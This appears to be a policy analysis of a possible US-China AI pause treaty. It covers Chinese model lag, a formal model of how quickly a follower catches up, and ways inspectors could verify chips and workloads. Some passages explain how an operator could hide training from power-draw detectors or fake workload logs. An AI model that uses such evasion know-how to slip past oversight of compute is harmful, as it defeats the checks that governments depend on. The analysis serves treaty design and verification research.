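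None of these figures measures the gap between the two countries. An open model can trail closed models from its own country. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind the leading closed models, which are also American, on Raschka's measure. That is almost twice as far behind as Kimi. Labs also have models they haven't released. Raschka notes that they may have reached these scores earlier in private, and a government planning a breakout would use its labs' best model, released or not. If American labs hold their models back for longer than Chinese labs do, the true gap is wider than the public one.

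The measured gap also depends on the test. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that another index placed the model above every American model but one on the day it launched. But its predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 32.2 percent when American and British officials tested its hacking ability in July, while top US models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Raschka had put K3 only 95 days behind at its release. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private figure is probably the better guide to general ability.

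A low score can also be deliberate. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot limited the newer Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A government could ask for a version without the limit. A lag of three to ten months is about as precise as the public evidence allows. That estimate doesn't show how fast Chinese labs could advance if American labs stopped, which is what a treaty's negotiators would most want to know.

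### How a follower catches up

Gan's model gives the follower two ways to advance. It does its own research, and it picks up the leader's methods through publication, copying, hiring or theft, which Gan calls diffusion. Let a be the progress the follower makes each month by itself, G the capability gap, and δ the share of that gap that diffusion closes each month. Then

follower's monthly progress = a + δ × G

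When the leader stops, the follower's own research continues at the same pace, but diffusion weakens as the gap closes. If the gap was G₀ when the leader stopped, the follower catches up after

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

T* is the catch-up time in months, ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the follower's rate of progress from diffusion divided by its rate of progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops.

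Gan then compares T* with the raw lead, meaning how many months behind the follower was while both countries were advancing. If it was keeping pace, it was covering a + δG₀ each month, so the raw lead is G₀ / (a + δG₀). Dividing one by the other leaves only u:

T* / raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

If the raw lead is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, the ratio is 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies 3.9/4.9, or about 80 percent, of the follower's progress and closes about 13 percent of the gap each month. The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months after the leader stops. The rest takes another six months, because by then the follower is relying mostly on its own research.

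Gan deduced the 80 percent from two AI Futures Project guesses, a catch-up time of about a year and a raw lead of four to eight months. Diffusion's share would be 94 percent with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead. A follower that had no help from diffusion would catch up in exactly the raw lead. If China's mix of copying and original research resembles the six-month example, its catch-up time is twice its lag. Raschka's three-month lag would then mean a catch-up time of six months, and Epoch's lag of six to seven months in hacking would mean 12 to 14.

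A covert project would probably have to leave most of the country's chips where inspectors could see them. If the follower had a quarter of its usual research compute, the formula gives a catch-up time of about 16 months, only four months longer than with all of it. The follower's own research would run at half speed under Gan's square-root rule, but diffusion would be unaffected.

The formula's main weakness is its assumption that diffusion is steady. If the trailing side stole the leader's best model, it could close most of the gap in a day and would then need only enough chips to run it. But a treaty that stopped labs from publishing their methods could slow diffusion considerably. Either change would matter more than an error of a month or two in the measured lag.

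### What would lengthen the catch-up time

Gan tests three changes in a fuller version of the model, in which the follower's research speeds up as its AI models improve. He also estimates the risk of catastrophe if the leader alone pauses for as long as it can without losing its lead. All the figures are illustrative, including his starting assumption of an 80 percent risk if both countries race.

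| Change | Catch-up time | Risk with the leader's longest pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Follower's research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Follower's own research runs 25% slower | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Diffusion runs half as fast | 14.9 months | 18% |

Slower research represents limits on chips, and slower diffusion represents better security at the leading labs. Security looks much more effective here, partly because Gan cuts diffusion by half but the follower's own research by only a quarter. When the catch-up time is twice the raw lead, a 10 percent cut in either adds about 0.6 months. Security still has an advantage because research speed scales with the square root of compute. To slow the follower's research by a quarter, the leader would have to take away about 44 percent of the follower's research compute, and this would gain only six weeks.

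The United States is trying to limit China's access to AI compute. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Chinese companies have made up part of the difference by renting American chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, restricts such rentals. Suppliers now need a license to provide advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China.

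According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, the threshold applies to several data centers together if they work as one. It is about 760 H100s, estimated from that chip's rated speed. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license, or they risk losing access to American chips later. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many American companies. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing limits on chip shipments. BIS also discloses that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the AI talks with Beijing, therefore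 also heads a department that helped write the newest restriction on China.

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could lag by up to nine months. Moonshot has an interest in making the rule sound damaging. The rule also does not cut it off entirely, since small data centers are exempt and larger ones can apply for licenses. A longer wait between releases may not increase the lag by the same amount, because each release could be a bigger improvement.

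American companies are meanwhile making it harder for Chinese labs to train on their models' outputs. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes this campaign and the tightening of chip access as attacks on methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. Together they weaken the follower's two sources of progress, while Gan's table varies only one at a time. If they work, Washington would have more time to respond to a Chinese breakout, but they would not slow an American one.

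### What an intelligence explosion adds

Once AI research speeds up, a lag in months is a poor measure of how far apart two countries are. In Gan's main example, a follower that is six months behind when models can first automate machine-learning engineering trails by only about 6 percent of the distance to superhuman research. If it were still six months behind when the leader reached superhuman research, it would trail by about 70 percent of that distance. Even with a lag of three months, Raschka's figure, the follower would be only halfway there.

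An American breakout would differ from a Chinese one because the United States is already ahead. Every month of secret work would add to its lead, but it would have no leader to copy. Because progress in Gan's example comes mostly at the end, China might see little reason for alarm for a long time and then have very little time to respond.

How fast either project could go depends partly on whether AI progress can keep accelerating without more chips, which is disputed. Researchers who expect a software intelligence explosion think better methods could sustain it on the chips a lab already has. Suppose each discovery lets a lab run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If each discovery also takes one and a half times as much work as the last, a 12-month wait for one would be followed by a wait of nine months, then one of less than seven. If each takes two and a half times as much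 work, every wait is a quarter longer than the last and the explosion dies out.

Skeptics argue that waiting for experiments would limit how much AI could speed up research. If a lab spends half its time thinking and coding and the other half running experiments on its chips, AI that did the thinking and coding instantly would only double the lab's pace. Others reply that better methods reduce the compute each experiment needs, and that better researchers need fewer experiments. That seems right for small experiments. It is less convincing for discoveries that only show up in very large training runs, though Davidson thinks this problem would slow progress only a little.

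In Gan's main example, compute doubles every six months while AI's contribution also grows. Letting only one grow at a time shows how much each adds to the acceleration.

| What grows in Gan's equation | Time to superhuman research | Time for the second half |
|---|---|---|
| AI's contribution and compute | 18 months | 3 months |
| AI's contribution only | 32 months | 8 months |
| Compute only | 30 months | 9 months |

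With these values, software alone produces an explosion, but it takes almost twice as long. That can't settle the dispute, because Gan's equation multiplies the two terms. In that equation, more productive AI researchers always help, however few chips they have, which is what skeptics doubt. Recent history can't settle it either. The world's new AI computing capacity has been doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues, so nobody has yet seen how quickly AI improves when compute stays constant.

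A treaty would be much easier to enforce if the skeptics were right, because inspectors who controlled the chips would also control the speed of research. Suppose a covert project had a tenth of a leading lab's research compute and started from models that could automate engineering. Under Gan's equation, it would need about eight years to reach superhuman research if it could not add chips, but less than three if its supply doubled every six months. Keeping new chips away from a hidden project therefore matters more than finding every chip it already has. If research depends less on compute than Gan assumes, the project would be faster in both cases. A tenth of the chips gives 32 percent of the speed under the square-root rule, but 56 percent if speed grows with the fourth root.

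Forecasts of how long the explosion would last are extremely uncertain. Gan cites several from the AI Futures Project for the step from automated engineering to superhuman research. Their medians range from nine to 18 months, but they leave a one-in-ten chance that the step takes longer than 3.6 years in the fastest case and longer than 15.5 years in the slowest. Governments therefore can't count on having 18 months to respond, or assume that a treaty would need to last only a year or two.

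### Passing a paused leader is not the same as winning

A follower that overtakes a paused leader can still lose the race. Gan considers a follower that breaks out on the first day of a 36-month pause, while the leader doesn't notice and stays paused until the end. The follower passes the leader after 12 months. It then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at 13 percent of the speed the leader would manage with the same models. The leader restarts in month 36 and still reaches superhuman research first, in month 39.6.

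The leader finishes so quickly because data centers kept growing during the pause. Compute doubles six times in 36 months, a 64-fold increase, which makes research eight times as fast under the square-root rule. In this example, the leader still wins the race even if a breakout goes undetected for three years.

That is reassuring only if the follower is as weak as Gan assumes. He has it working at 13 percent of the leader's speed, which by his rule takes less than 2 percent of the leader's compute. By Epoch's count, China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, which would let it do its own research at about 37 percent of the American pace. With that figure in Gan's equations, the follower would finish in about month 32, before the leader had restarted. The comparison is rough because Epoch's count is based on where chips are rather than who uses them for research. But the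 follower would need only about 5 percent of the leader's compute to win if it went undetected.

The leader could protect itself by slowing down instead of stopping. Gan shows that the follower never overtakes as long as the leader progresses at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. Against a follower as weak as the one in his example, the leader would need to use only 0.86 percent of its compute for research. Against a follower with a seventh of its compute, it would need about 7 percent. The gap would still shrink, leaving the leader less and less time to react to anything unexpected.

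A temporary lead could also be very valuable in itself. In Gan's example, the follower eventually loses, but it first leads for about two years, from month 12 until roughly month 38. During that time it might break into the original leader's networks, steal its research or sabotage its data centers to keep it from restarting. Gan's treaty game assumes that such a lead matters, so the original leader must respond before the follower passes it. If only finishing first counted, the original leader could safely respond much later. Officials would have to decide which assumption to plan for without knowing what AI at that level could do, and the cautious choice is to treat being overtaken as a defeat.

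## What inspectors could detect

The number of chips a country could hide largely determines how fast its covert project could go, and so how much warning its rival would have. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two jobs, confirming that a country's declared computers are doing what it says they are and that it has no large undeclared ones. The first is mostly an engineering problem, and inspectors could eventually do it well. The second becomes harder as better AI methods reduce the number of chips needed for a violation.

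### Checking declared computers

Each government would first give inspectors a list of its AI data centers, and inspectors would visit them, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Governments could begin this immediately if they allowed the visits, according to Scher and Thiergart. Later, signals exchanged between the chips and servers around the world could help inspectors confirm where the chips are, since the delay shows roughly how far a chip is from each server. This would require more secure chips, because anyone who extracted the secret key that identifies a chip could make it appear to be somewhere else.

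New chips are easier to track than old ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three companies make the fast memory AI chips need. Inspectors at a handful of plants could track each chip from the factory to a monitored data center. A secret chip factory would also be larger and easier to find than the data centers it supplied.

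Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for, so each data center would also keep a log of its chips' work. Inspectors would pick pieces of the log at random, rerun that work on separate computers and check that the results matched. They would then add up the chip-hours the confirmed work must have taken. The data center would pass if the chip-hours left unaccounted for were too few for a forbidden training run. A small sample can be enough to catch faking. If a data center has faked 300 pieces of its log and inspectors rerun a random 1 percent of all the pieces, they have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one fake.

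Rerunning the work would expose a company's models and code, so the two governments would need a small data center that neither could spy on or tamper with. Baker and colleagues list this among the things still to be built. Inspectors would also need ways to spot code and data designed to fool the check, and to allow for the small differences that can appear when an AI chip repeats the same task.

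An operator could leave work out of its log, so inspectors also need evidence from other sources, such as the traffic between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, whereas chips answering users' questions need to send out little more than text. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record a data center's traffic for later checking, but the design is only schematic. A cruder solution is to restrict the traffic, as Plan A would during its first year. In one version that Scher and Thiergart describe, chips would have fast connections within groups of 128 but very slow ones to everything else. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

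Power use is another source of evidence. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the supply cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He trained a detector only on permitted work, so it would flag anything unfamiliar without needing examples of every way to disguise training. It caught all 188 training sessions hidden among ordinary requests, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. An earlier detector that had learned to recognize training caught only 43 percent of one disguised kind of training.

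This is a strong result, but it comes from one chip running a small model. An operator could also sabotage the method at the start, because inspectors have to set the alarm threshold using samples of permitted work recorded on the operator's own chip. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the half-hour recording, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

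Inspectors can learn much less from power readings about how much computation a chip has done. The energy each operation uses depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest operator might use anywhere from 1 to 1.5 units of energy per operation, and that a hidden operation uses half a unit. A cheat who does the declared work at 1 unit per operation could run one hidden operation for every declared one, and the total would be 1.5 units per declared operation, which is still within the honest range.

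*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates from measurements of Nvidia A100 chips that power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity. This worst-case figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 41 percent. The upper limit falls to 5.9 percent if inspectors can also rerun the declared work and impose further restrictions.

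Even 5.9 percent of a data center with 10,000 H100s is almost 600 chips, which could reach the MIRI draft's limit for a training run in roughly three to seven weeks. However, the hidden work would be spread thinly across the building, and limits on traffic between chips would make it hard to combine into one large run. Inspectors would therefore need to use several methods at once.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
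|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Declared chips stay where they are | Usable now, with access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Someone is running a secret project | Usable now, but reliability is unclear |
| Limits on traffic between chips | Chips cannot easily train together | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Power sensors | Unexpected work on a chip | Works on one chip in a laboratory |
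| Network recording and rerunning work | The log is accurate and complete | Needs new devices and a data center both sides trust |
| Add-on processors for existing chips | Each chip does only what its owner declared | Under two years to design and test one version |
| Security features inside chips | The same, with less equipment | Needs more research, and probably new chips |

Forecasts differ on how long the technical work would take. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most methods needed years of research, though they thought engineers could design and test one add-on processor in less than two years. Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring equipment in Plan A would take one to two years and that organizations are already working on it. Cost is a smaller obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars and that each new data center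 would cost perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent more.

If governments wanted a treaty before the inspection equipment was ready, they could partly make up for its absence with more intrusive access, such as inspectors living at the data centers. As a last resort, they could switch off any chips that inspectors could not check. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one place. Starting this way would be expensive, but a halt would not have to wait for the equipment.

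### Finding hidden computers

Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million untraced. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell inspectors where it is. A public search of permits, company documents and satellite images matched only 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings. The search covered only the largest sites, so governments with access to company records should do much better.

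Searching from above works for large data centers because they produce so much heat. One with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building that size. In one test, a program that looked for data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that.

| Size in H100s | Power use | What an observer might see |
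|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those at a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a concealed facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the largest would be hard to hide. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can. But a cheat could split its chips among many buildings, since newer training methods let separate data centers work together. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings.

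Tracking works poorly for chips that disappear before the treaty begins. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a government expecting a ban might stockpile chips in advance, or refuse to let inspectors into military data centers. Smuggling has already left large gaps in the records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of China's total compute. Many of these chips may sit in ordinary commercial data centers that Beijing could declare. If Beijing didn't declare them, American sales records would be of little help in finding them.

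Whistleblowers and interviews can reveal violations that satellites miss. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests paying whistleblowers and offering them and their families asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as they can interview staff at chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That treaty also lets member countries demand an inspection of any site at short notice, although none has ever done so.

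Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a covert project when more people know about it. If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 people has an 87 percent chance of exposure that year, and a project with 20 people has an 18 percent chance. Governments would pick loyal staff and watch them closely, so the real odds could be much lower. Still, a large project would have to hide its staff as well as its buildings, which would make it harder to keep secret than a small one.

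### How much a covert project could do

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most are in enormous data centers, and investigators could trace the rest through the records of chip designers and manufacturers. Finding them would require access that outside researchers lack, and a serious effort by each government before the other has moved its chips.

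The missing 1.5 percent could still equal about 3 million H100s, since the world in AI Futures Project's scenario has compute equal to about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029. In the version of the scenario where China cheats, it hides about 500,000. The team estimates that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's compute without giving Washington clear evidence. At the top of that range, the covert project would be more than five times as large as the one in the scenario.

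Astral Codex Ten reports that a covert project using the missing chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive lead. A reader of the scenario found this baffling, because without a deal the leading companies would have reached superintelligence in about another year. AI Futures Project replied that the covert project would have far less compute. Without a deal, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would have been doing AI research, 200 times as many as the covert project has. Under Gan's rule that research speed grows with the square root of compute, the covert project would work about 14 times more slowly, so a year's progress would take about 14 years. If speed instead grew with the fourth root of compute, it would take less than four years.

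That comparison leaves out two advantages for the covert project. Its own AI models would speed up its research as they improved, and it could use methods published by the legal projects. But worn-out chips would slow it down. One commenter on the scenario suggested that most AI chips break after about five years of use, and a covert project would have trouble replacing them without being noticed.

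The scenario puts the covert project's chance of success below 10 percent, because the project would have to both stay hidden and advance fast enough to win. The 20 percent estimate from one of Plan A's co-authors covers more than outright success. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China would gain from slowing America down even if its covert project failed. That is a fair reason not to treat a low chance of victory as proof that cheating would be against China's interests. But the deal would also slow most of China's own research, and China would lose the deal's benefits if inspectors caught it cheating.

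The estimate also depends on competent American enforcement and an early start. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI can fully automate coding, and the team considers covert projects much more worrying if the deal begins later. Anthropic's figures suggest that the assumption of an early start may soon be out of date. The team's members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing and remain very uncertain.

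A hidden cluster would also matter more under some treaties than others. AI Futures Project says 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A but might bring one under a long halt, while legal projects are paused.

### Research that needs few chips

A hidden cluster can become dangerous without growing. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous AI system currently takes 100,000 H100s a year to train, and that inspectors can find any hidden cluster with 10,000 or more. A country hides 9,000. At first it has less than a tenth of what it needs. If better methods cut the required compute by a factor of g each year, the hidden cluster becomes large enough after

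t = ln(100,000 / 9,000) / ln(g)

years. With g equal to 3, the rate behind the MIRI draft's research ban, that takes about 2.2 years. Inspectors could do their job perfectly throughout and still miss the danger, because they would be looking for clusters above a limit that had become too high.

| What happens to AI methods | When 9,000 chips become enough |
|---|---|
| The compute needed falls by a factor of three each year | After 2.2 years |
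| One discovery cuts it sevenfold, then progress continues as before | 5 months after the discovery |
| Research effort falls by 90 percent, and progress slows with its square root | After 7 years |
| Research effort falls by 90 percent, and progress slows in proportion | After 22 years |

The last two rows show why some treaty designers want to restrict research as well as chips. Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would reduce it to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, since most people obey the law and investors would leave. According to the table, even a 90 percent cut might gain anywhere from five to 20 extra years. The benefit depends on how much progress a small number of determined researchers can make.

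Researchers using small, hidden clusters might make quite a lot of progress. Scher cites an investigation of the new methods used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had discovered about half of those methods using computing power equal to fewer than eight H100s. Nobody could reliably find every cluster that small. Inspectors under the MIRI draft would not try to, since it allows people to keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites.

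The other half needed more compute. Testing whether a promising idea works at scale also takes more compute, and many ideas fail. A secret team could collect ideas with little compute, but it would have to risk a larger, more visible experiment to learn which ones mattered. This would give inspectors a real chance to catch the team, although the experiment could still be too small to see from a satellite.

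A research ban would be easiest to check at companies that already do AI research. Scher's 28 possible verification methods include placing full-time auditors inside labs, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every American nuclear plant. An AI system could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect the company's other secrets. Inspectors could require several employees from different departments to sign statements that no forbidden research was under way. They could also test new models for improvements that the approved methods didn't explain.

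These methods would be less effective against a secret government program whose staff and location inspectors didn't know. Lie detectors could help if they improved as Plan A predicts, but scientists have not established that today's polygraphs are reliable for screening. International search warrants might turn up notes and experiment records if investigators already had a suspect, but finding one would still depend mainly on spies and informants.

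Automated research makes violations harder to detect. A government can easily copy AI researchers, and the copies will not defect, seek asylum or worry about prison. If 20 people can direct the work of thousands of AI systems, a whistleblower seems much less likely to come forward. However, inspectors could monitor everything these systems write at declared data centers, which would be hard to justify for human researchers. Scher also proposes restricting some chips to approved models. Both measures would protect a treaty only where inspectors could see the chips.

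### Publishing the research

Plan A would require companies to publish nearly all their frontier research, so that outsiders could spot dangerous methods and neither country could quietly build up an advantage. If a company's model improved by more than its published methods could explain, other researchers would have reason to ask why. Publication would also discourage companies from spending heavily on new methods, since competitors could use them at once.

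The same openness would help covert projects, and governments could not take back a method once companies had published it. In the example above, the hidden cluster would benefit from every published improvement even if its own staff discovered nothing.

Kokotajlo defends openness partly because the public needs information to judge whether new AI systems are safe. He worries that banning researchers from discussing certain ideas would make that harder, though he is open to stricter rules if they gain political support. Plan A also favors methods that are hard to copy, such as those that work only with enormous amounts of compute, to limit leakage. This would help against a project with half a million chips, and even more against a smaller one.

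Companies might not publish everything that mattered, and inspectors can check that a company has published a paper much more easily than they can check that the paper is complete. One skeptical commenter on the scenario imagines an Indian company that improves its model and publishes a paper too vague for others to reproduce. American regulators spend months trying to find out what happened, and by then companies in several countries have copied the method.

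One of Plan A's co-authors has reportedly conceded that most of the slowdown in new methods would have to come from regulation. Transparency is therefore better suited to detecting cheating at declared labs than to replacing limits on research. Requiring publication would make less sense under a treaty that froze the frontier, because there would be fewer legal projects to compare and spreading methods that a covert project could use would do more harm.

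### Chips that enforce the rules

Inspectors can report a violation but can't stop it, so some researchers would like the chips themselves to block forbidden work. *Part III* of a series on this idea (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". A second processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip, would check what the chip was doing. It could give inspectors proof that the chip had followed the rules, or stop the chip from breaking them, for example by preventing it from joining a large training run.

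The United States and China would both have to trust the device. If they could not agree on one design, each could supply its own security processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. Each could also build a protective case, with one case inside the other. Inspectors would watch the factories and take some finished devices apart. If they tested one in every thousand devices, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one fake in a batch with 1,000 fakes, and a 99 percent chance in a batch with 5,000. That would deter anyone who needed thousands of compromised chips for training, but it would do little to deter a thief who wanted to copy a powerful model, since Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device might be enough.

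According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the security features that can prove what software a chip is running do not yet work across several AI chips at once. Frontier training uses hundreds or thousands of chips, so inspectors can't yet rely on these features to check it. Even after better chips arrived, governments would have to add devices to the old ones, keep them under inspection or take them out of service.

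If a treaty relied only on inspection, a government could expel the inspectors and return its data centers to training, so the treaty would last only while the other government could respond in time. Chips that enforced the rules would make a sudden exit harder, because the government would first have to get around their controls or replace them.

The rules built into the chips would need updating as AI methods improved. If both governments had to approve each update, either could block a necessary change. If permissions expired when the two sides disagreed, a diplomatic quarrel could shut down useful data centers. Aarne and Petrie's proposals include a basic set of rules that would stay in force when newer ones lapsed. This would reduce the risk of a shutdown but could leave the chips following outdated limits.

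Enforcement could also fail without warning. A government that discovered a way around the device could start training while its rival still believed the chips prevented it. A country might also hide a flaw in the device that let it restrict the other's chips. Governments could reduce both risks by keeping inspectors and independent sensors in place after installing the new hardware, though one of the main reasons to want that hardware is to avoid such intrusive inspections.

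## How much detection is enough, and why the answer changes

Inspectors would miss some violations however good their equipment was, so negotiators have to decide how much detection is enough. In Gan's model, inspectors need to catch only enough breakouts to make cheating a bad bet. In his main example, surprisingly little detection is enough when a pause begins. The amount needed rises each month, and after about a year and a half it costs more than either government would pay.

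### What each government stands to gain

Gan models one round of decisions at a review date. The leader proposes a level of inspection, and the follower accepts or refuses. If they agree, both pay for the inspections, and then each either pauses or secretly advances. If only one advances and inspectors find the violation in time, the other restarts its own program. If they don't, the breakout succeeds.

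He gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and another 4 for having sole control over what follows. Two countries that both pause, or that both race, expect to share control equally. Each outcome is then worth

payoff = chance of avoiding catastrophe × (1 + 4 × share of control) − cost

| Outcome for one country | Risk of catastrophe | Share of control | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
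| It breaks out and the rival waits | 20% | All | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 10% | Half | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | Half | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 20% | None | 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoners' dilemma, so without inspections both countries race and get 1.0 each. A deal that held would give each country 1.5 more, with 0.9 from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from the money saved on development.

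### Why a 32 percent chance can deter

A government that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, its rival restarts and it gets 1.0. Let q be the chance of being caught in time. The government does at least as well by keeping the deal when

2.5 ≥ q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2

which requires q to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. The figure is low because a cheater has more to lose than to gain. Getting away with it adds 0.7 to what the deal already provides, and getting caught costs 1.5.

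Gan turns this chance into a monitoring intensity, m, the expected number of true findings per month while a violation is under way. If the response window lasts w months, the chance that inspectors find nothing in that time is e^(−m × w). This chance must be no more than 1.5/2.2, so

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w = 0.383 / w

The 0.383 measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so w is 12 and m must be at least 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a violation, far longer than the 12-month window, but the threat of being caught would still deter a breakout. Whistleblowers alone might provide enough detection. If each member of a covert project had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 38 people would meet the standard.

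Inspections also have to be worth their price. In Gan's example each unit of monitoring intensity costs each country 27, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from the deal. So m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. Setting the two limits equal gives the shortest window at which a deal still works:

w = 0.383 / 0.056 = 6.89 months (before rounding)

Some level of inspection is both strong enough to deter violations and acceptable to both countries if the window is longer than this, but no level is if the window is shorter.

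The level of monitoring that deters cheating gives little protection if someone cheats anyway. Inspectors would have a 32 percent chance of catching a breakout in time, so a breakout would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that success rate to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country 5.2, more than three times the 1.5 it gains from the deal. Even if both governments spent their entire gain on monitoring, inspectors would have only a 49 percent chance of catching a breakout in time.

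The treaty would therefore depend on both governments weighing the odds roughly as Gan does. A leader might not be deterred if he overrated his own spies' ability to hide a project, or if he expected to lose power soon and was willing to gamble. A government that would see a rival's successful breakout as a disaster has good reason to want more inspection than the minimum, but in this example one side would refuse to go much beyond it.

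### How the clock runs

During a pause, the visible gap between the two countries stays the same, but both keep building data centers. In Gan's example, this doubles the speed of the follower's own research every year, so a later breakout closes the same gap in less time.

Gan calls this the agreement clock. The table shows how the follower's catch-up time, which sets the response window, shrinks during a 36-month pause. The last column gives the deal's value to each country after it pays for the least monitoring needed to deter cheating. On the same scale, a race is worth 1.0.

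| Months into the pause | Response window | Findings needed per month | Value of the deal after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the two governments would no longer both accept and keep the deal. Inspections could still deter a breakout at month 24, but they would be so burdensome that each government would rather race. A covert project that was large enough to detect with 38 people at the start would now need about 80.

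A fixed detection standard would go out of date in the same way. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to find any breakout within ten months. That is enough on the first day, when the follower needs 12 months to catch up. A year later the follower needs only 8.61 months, so inspectors could meet their deadline and still report the violation more than a month after the follower had caught up. Gan suggests writing a standard that tightens over time, or scheduling an earlier restart.

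### What moves the date

| Change to the main example | Last month at which the deal works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much, and restarting takes two months | 25.4 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
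| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The intelligence explosion takes 36 months at full speed, not 18 | 19.1 |

Cheaper monitoring helps most. If monitoring costs half as much, the deal works until month 31.8, when too little of the pause is left for a cheater to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. If it costs twice as much, the deal needs a window of almost 14 months, which it doesn't have even on the first day.

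Each month that a government takes to restart its program also shortens the deal by about four months, since the window is only useful if there is time left to act. A government that wanted the treaty to last would have to keep its research teams and data centers ready to restart, but its rival might see this as preparation to cheat.

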